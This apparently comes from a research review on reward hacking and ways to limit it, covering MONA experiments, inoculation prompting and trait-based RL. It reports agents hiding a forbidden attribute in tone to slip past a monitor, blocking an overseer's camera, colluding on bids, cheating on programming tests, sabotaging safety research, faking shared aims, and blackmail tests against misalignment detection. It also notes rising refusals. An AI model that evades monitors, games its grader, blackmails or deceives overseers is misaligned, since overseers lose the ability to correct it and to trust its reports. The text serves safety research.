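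Agents trained by ordinary RL scored higher than is possible without using nationality, yet almost never set off the monitor. They had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one example, the rewrite described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably. When the researchers changed the applicant to English, the rewrite described the same figures as leaving "very little disposable income". Changing only the nationality made the ordinary agents' decisions much worse but did not affect the MONA agents' decisions, so only the ordinary agents conditioned on nationality by the definition used earlier.

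The experiment shows that outcome reward taught the ordinary agents to use a fact about the applicant, but it provides little evidence that it taught them about the monitor overseeing them. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake, so mentioning nationality earned a reward. The agent still left nationality out and hid it in the tone. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

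In one variation, the agent did adapt to whoever read its work. The researchers replaced the overseer's forecast with a trial run, in which a frozen copy of the model read the rewritten application and made the decision. They then rewarded the agent based on how good that decision was. Training was still short-sighted, but the agent learned to write in a tone that swayed the frozen copy, and nationality again affected the decisions. The protection thus depends on the overseer judging a plan without testing its results. A prediction market could fail in the same way, because traders who spotted the hidden information would correctly forecast a high score, and the overseer would reward the agent without knowing why.

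### Varying how far ahead training looks

The third experiment varied the horizon. An agent on a small grid earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one box, it can put both boxes in the hole and earn nearly twice as much.

The agent never blocked the camera with a horizon of one step, but it did with longer horizons. When the researchers added errors to the overseer's forecasts, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without the hack. This is direct evidence that looking further ahead can make interfering with an overseer worthwhile. However, the main version of the experiment calculated the best plan from a complete description of the grid, so the agent did not have to learn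 what the camera did.

An attempt to show the same thing with more realistic knowledge failed. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, each with a private limit on what it could pay. Over an episode, each agent had the higher limit in exactly half of the auctions, so both could have earned more by taking turns to win at a very low price. The researchers expected ordinary RL to find this arrangement and MONA not to. Agents trained by ordinary RL did try it. They told each other their limits, and some signaled a high limit by opening with a bid of 0.0001 and a low one with 0.01. But they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as the MONA agents did, even though taking turns would have earned them more. The researchers attribute this to the training setup, which had much longer episodes and two agents learning at once.

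### What MONA costs

Almost by definition, agents trained with MONA get less measured reward than agents trained with ordinary RL. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, a move that experts first took for a blunder. An overseer forecasting its value would have scored it badly, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it.

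MONA can still do better than its overseer. Suppose the forecast is the reward that an expert with policy $\pi$ would go on to earn from the next state, written $V_\pi(s')$. In each state $s$, MONA then picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\bigl[V_\pi(s')\bigr],$$

which is the expected total from taking $a$ once and following the expert afterwards. One of the options is the action the expert would have taken, so MONA's choice is at least as good. A standard theorem shows that improving every choice in this way gives a policy that earns at least as much as the expert from every state. If the expert is already the best possible, so is MONA. An agent that merely imitates the expert can only equal it.

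Developers can also choose a horizon between one step and the whole task. An agent that looks further ahead usually earns more reward and has more opportunity to hack, but not always. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91 because the path that looks better over two steps ends badly. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when developers could usually still find and fix reward hacks.

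### Does rewarding approval make the overseer more worth modeling?

MONA makes every step's reward depend on someone's opinion, which could give an agent more reason to learn about that person. The paper's theorem partly supports this worry. A MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it does have an incentive to control the approval it is about to receive, for example by making a person believe that an action will turn out well. In the earlier example of the two reviewers, a single decision is judged immediately, so MONA would not change the value of information or the gradients.

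Scoring each step also gives the agent more evidence about its overseer. In the earlier example of a grader who likes bullet points, an ideal observer needed about 1,400 results to detect the preference. If an overseer scores 100 steps in each episode and the preference affects each score equally, 14 episodes are enough. If the agent can explain its action before the overseer scores it, which the researchers allow, the explanation gives the agent another way to influence the score.

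Under MONA, the agent has less to gain from what it knows. Suppose a friendly message to the overseer wastes effort, which lowers the score for its own step by 0.05, but raises each of the next 20 scores by 0.02. Ordinary RL credits the message with 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 and reinforces it. MONA counts only the 0.05 loss and discourages it. The agent gains nothing by learning how to build trust over weeks, who will review its work next month or how to disable a check before it matters. It gains only by knowing what will look good now, and the theorems on world models suggest that this can require much less knowledge. But if the message also raised the score for its own step by 0.10, MONA would reinforce it too.

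Which side is right probably depends on what the approval replaces. If a program scores a vending machine business, the agent has no judge to impress, and MONA would add one. If a client decides the reward at the end of a month-long project, the agent already has to please someone, and MONA removes the reward for spending that month influencing the client. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA does not address flattery within a single reply, and they propose combining it with better ways of judging single steps.

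MONA also changes why an agent would keep track of resources. An agent rewarded for its final balance has to save cash for a bill due next month. Under MONA, saving earns reward only if the overseer remembers the bill, so the agent learns about money from reward only as far as the overseer understands it. None of these experiments measured how much MONA agents knew about their overseers or their budgets. Researchers could measure part of this with Højmark and colleagues' grader gap by training two copies of one model on the same tasks, one with MONA and one without.

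### Inoculation prompting

Other researchers keep the outcome reward unchanged and try to change what a model learns from it. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during RL also began to misbehave elsewhere. Some sabotaged safety research or pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this spread from narrow to broad misbehavior *emergent misalignment*.

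The most reliable remedy was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheats and gets the reward, but it is now doing what it was told. Because the policy gradient adjusts the model's actions given its full context, including the prompt, training can reinforce following instructions instead of defying them.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They made the tests for 103 programming problems incorrect, so that models could pass only by cheating. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. Models became more misaligned only in runs where they learned to cheat. When the prompt described reward hacking as aligned behavior in this setting, the models cheated but scored about the same on misalignment as models that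 had never learned to cheat.

Two of their tests involve an overseer or a resource. In one, the model can use blackmail to stop its company from installing a system that would detect misalignment. In the other, a trading assistant can frame a colleague for breaking the rules, which would lead the board to expand the AI's share of trading. But in each scenario the model is told what it stands to gain, so the tests measure only whether it will act on such knowledge. An inoculated model may understand its grader just as well as the others, since it learned the same cheats.

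Jose and Stastny then tried to inoculate a model before RL. They trained it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find weaknesses. The model adopted this view and defended it in debates, but after RL it was more misaligned than models with no inoculation. On a scale from 0 to 1, its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. When they instead used documents to link reward hacking to particular ethical positions, a model that learned to hack did adopt those positions. They conclude that documents can create a new association but don't easily override one the model already has, such as the link between cheating and bad character. What a model learns from a reward thus depends partly on what it already associates with the rewarded behavior from earlier training.

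Inoculation prompting has not always worked. Jose and Stastny report that Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit in the models they tested. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* points out that even in MacDiarmid and colleagues' work, inoculated models became somewhat misaligned and still cheated after training. It also suggests that the effect may fade during a long training run. The prompt always recommends cheating, so reading it has no value of information, and the model can earn the same reward by cheating without reading it.

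Redwood Research proposes that, before RL, developers give the model a harmless wish to score well by whatever criteria they describe. RL might then strengthen this wish instead of a worse motive, and developers could neutralize it later by promising the model full marks whatever it does. To keep the model attentive to the stated criteria, they could occasionally change how they score it and tell it about the change. This would deliberately make information about the grader useful to the model. Redwood Research acknowledges the drawback that a model with one general wish to score well may plan better in unfamiliar situations than a model with a few fixed cheats. It had not yet published any tests of the idea.

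### Rewarding beneficial traits

OpenAI has tested whether rewarding different behavior in a small part of training can change what a model learns from the rest. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of a normal RL mixture with conversations designed to test 15 traits, including truthfulness, caution about risks and openness to correction. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the normal mixture alone.

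The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and benefit, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. It did significantly worse on three. When the researchers used only conversations about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, although none of the health conversations involved programming.

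A control run shows that the reward caused the improvement, which few studies of language models isolate this clearly. The control used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the traits. Rewarding the traits produced significant gains on seven of ten representative tests, and the control produced none.

The study measured behavior, including some use of power, but not how well either model understood its graders or its resources. The tests on which the model improved included MACHIAVELLI, the set of text games that measures how much power a player gains. A better score there could mean that the model noticed opportunities for power and passed them up, or that it paid less attention to them. The other 95% of training still used ordinary rewards, so any pressure from those tasks to learn about graders probably remained.

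The new reward could have added to that pressure, since a model can satisfy written criteria for honesty by being honest or by working out what the criteria reward. Jagadeesh and colleagues considered whether their model had only become better at recognizing tests. On 16 tests built from real users' conversations, it still beat the comparison model on 14, but by an average of only 3.6 points. Recognizing artificial tests is therefore unlikely to explain the whole improvement, but it could explain part of it. Metagaming by OpenAI's o3 fell on some tests after safety training but rose on another, which is a reason for caution.

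Refusals also rose, from 13.2% to 23.9% of responses on the safety tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% of everyday conversations. They don't explain most of the gains, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers compared only questions both models had answered. The model did not lose ability, and its score on a set of realistic software tasks rose from 23.4% to 30.5%.

Samyani and Jozdien (December 2026) repeated the main experiments with open models in *Beneficial Trait RL* and published their data. Rewarding the traits in GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller OpenAI model, again improved its behavior in subjects outside the training data and on separate alignment tests. It also made the model more resistant to prompts that gave it a harmful persona. The effects were much weaker in two newer models. Samyani and Jozdien suspect that their invented conversations were not good enough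 to teach those models much, and that the models had less room to improve.
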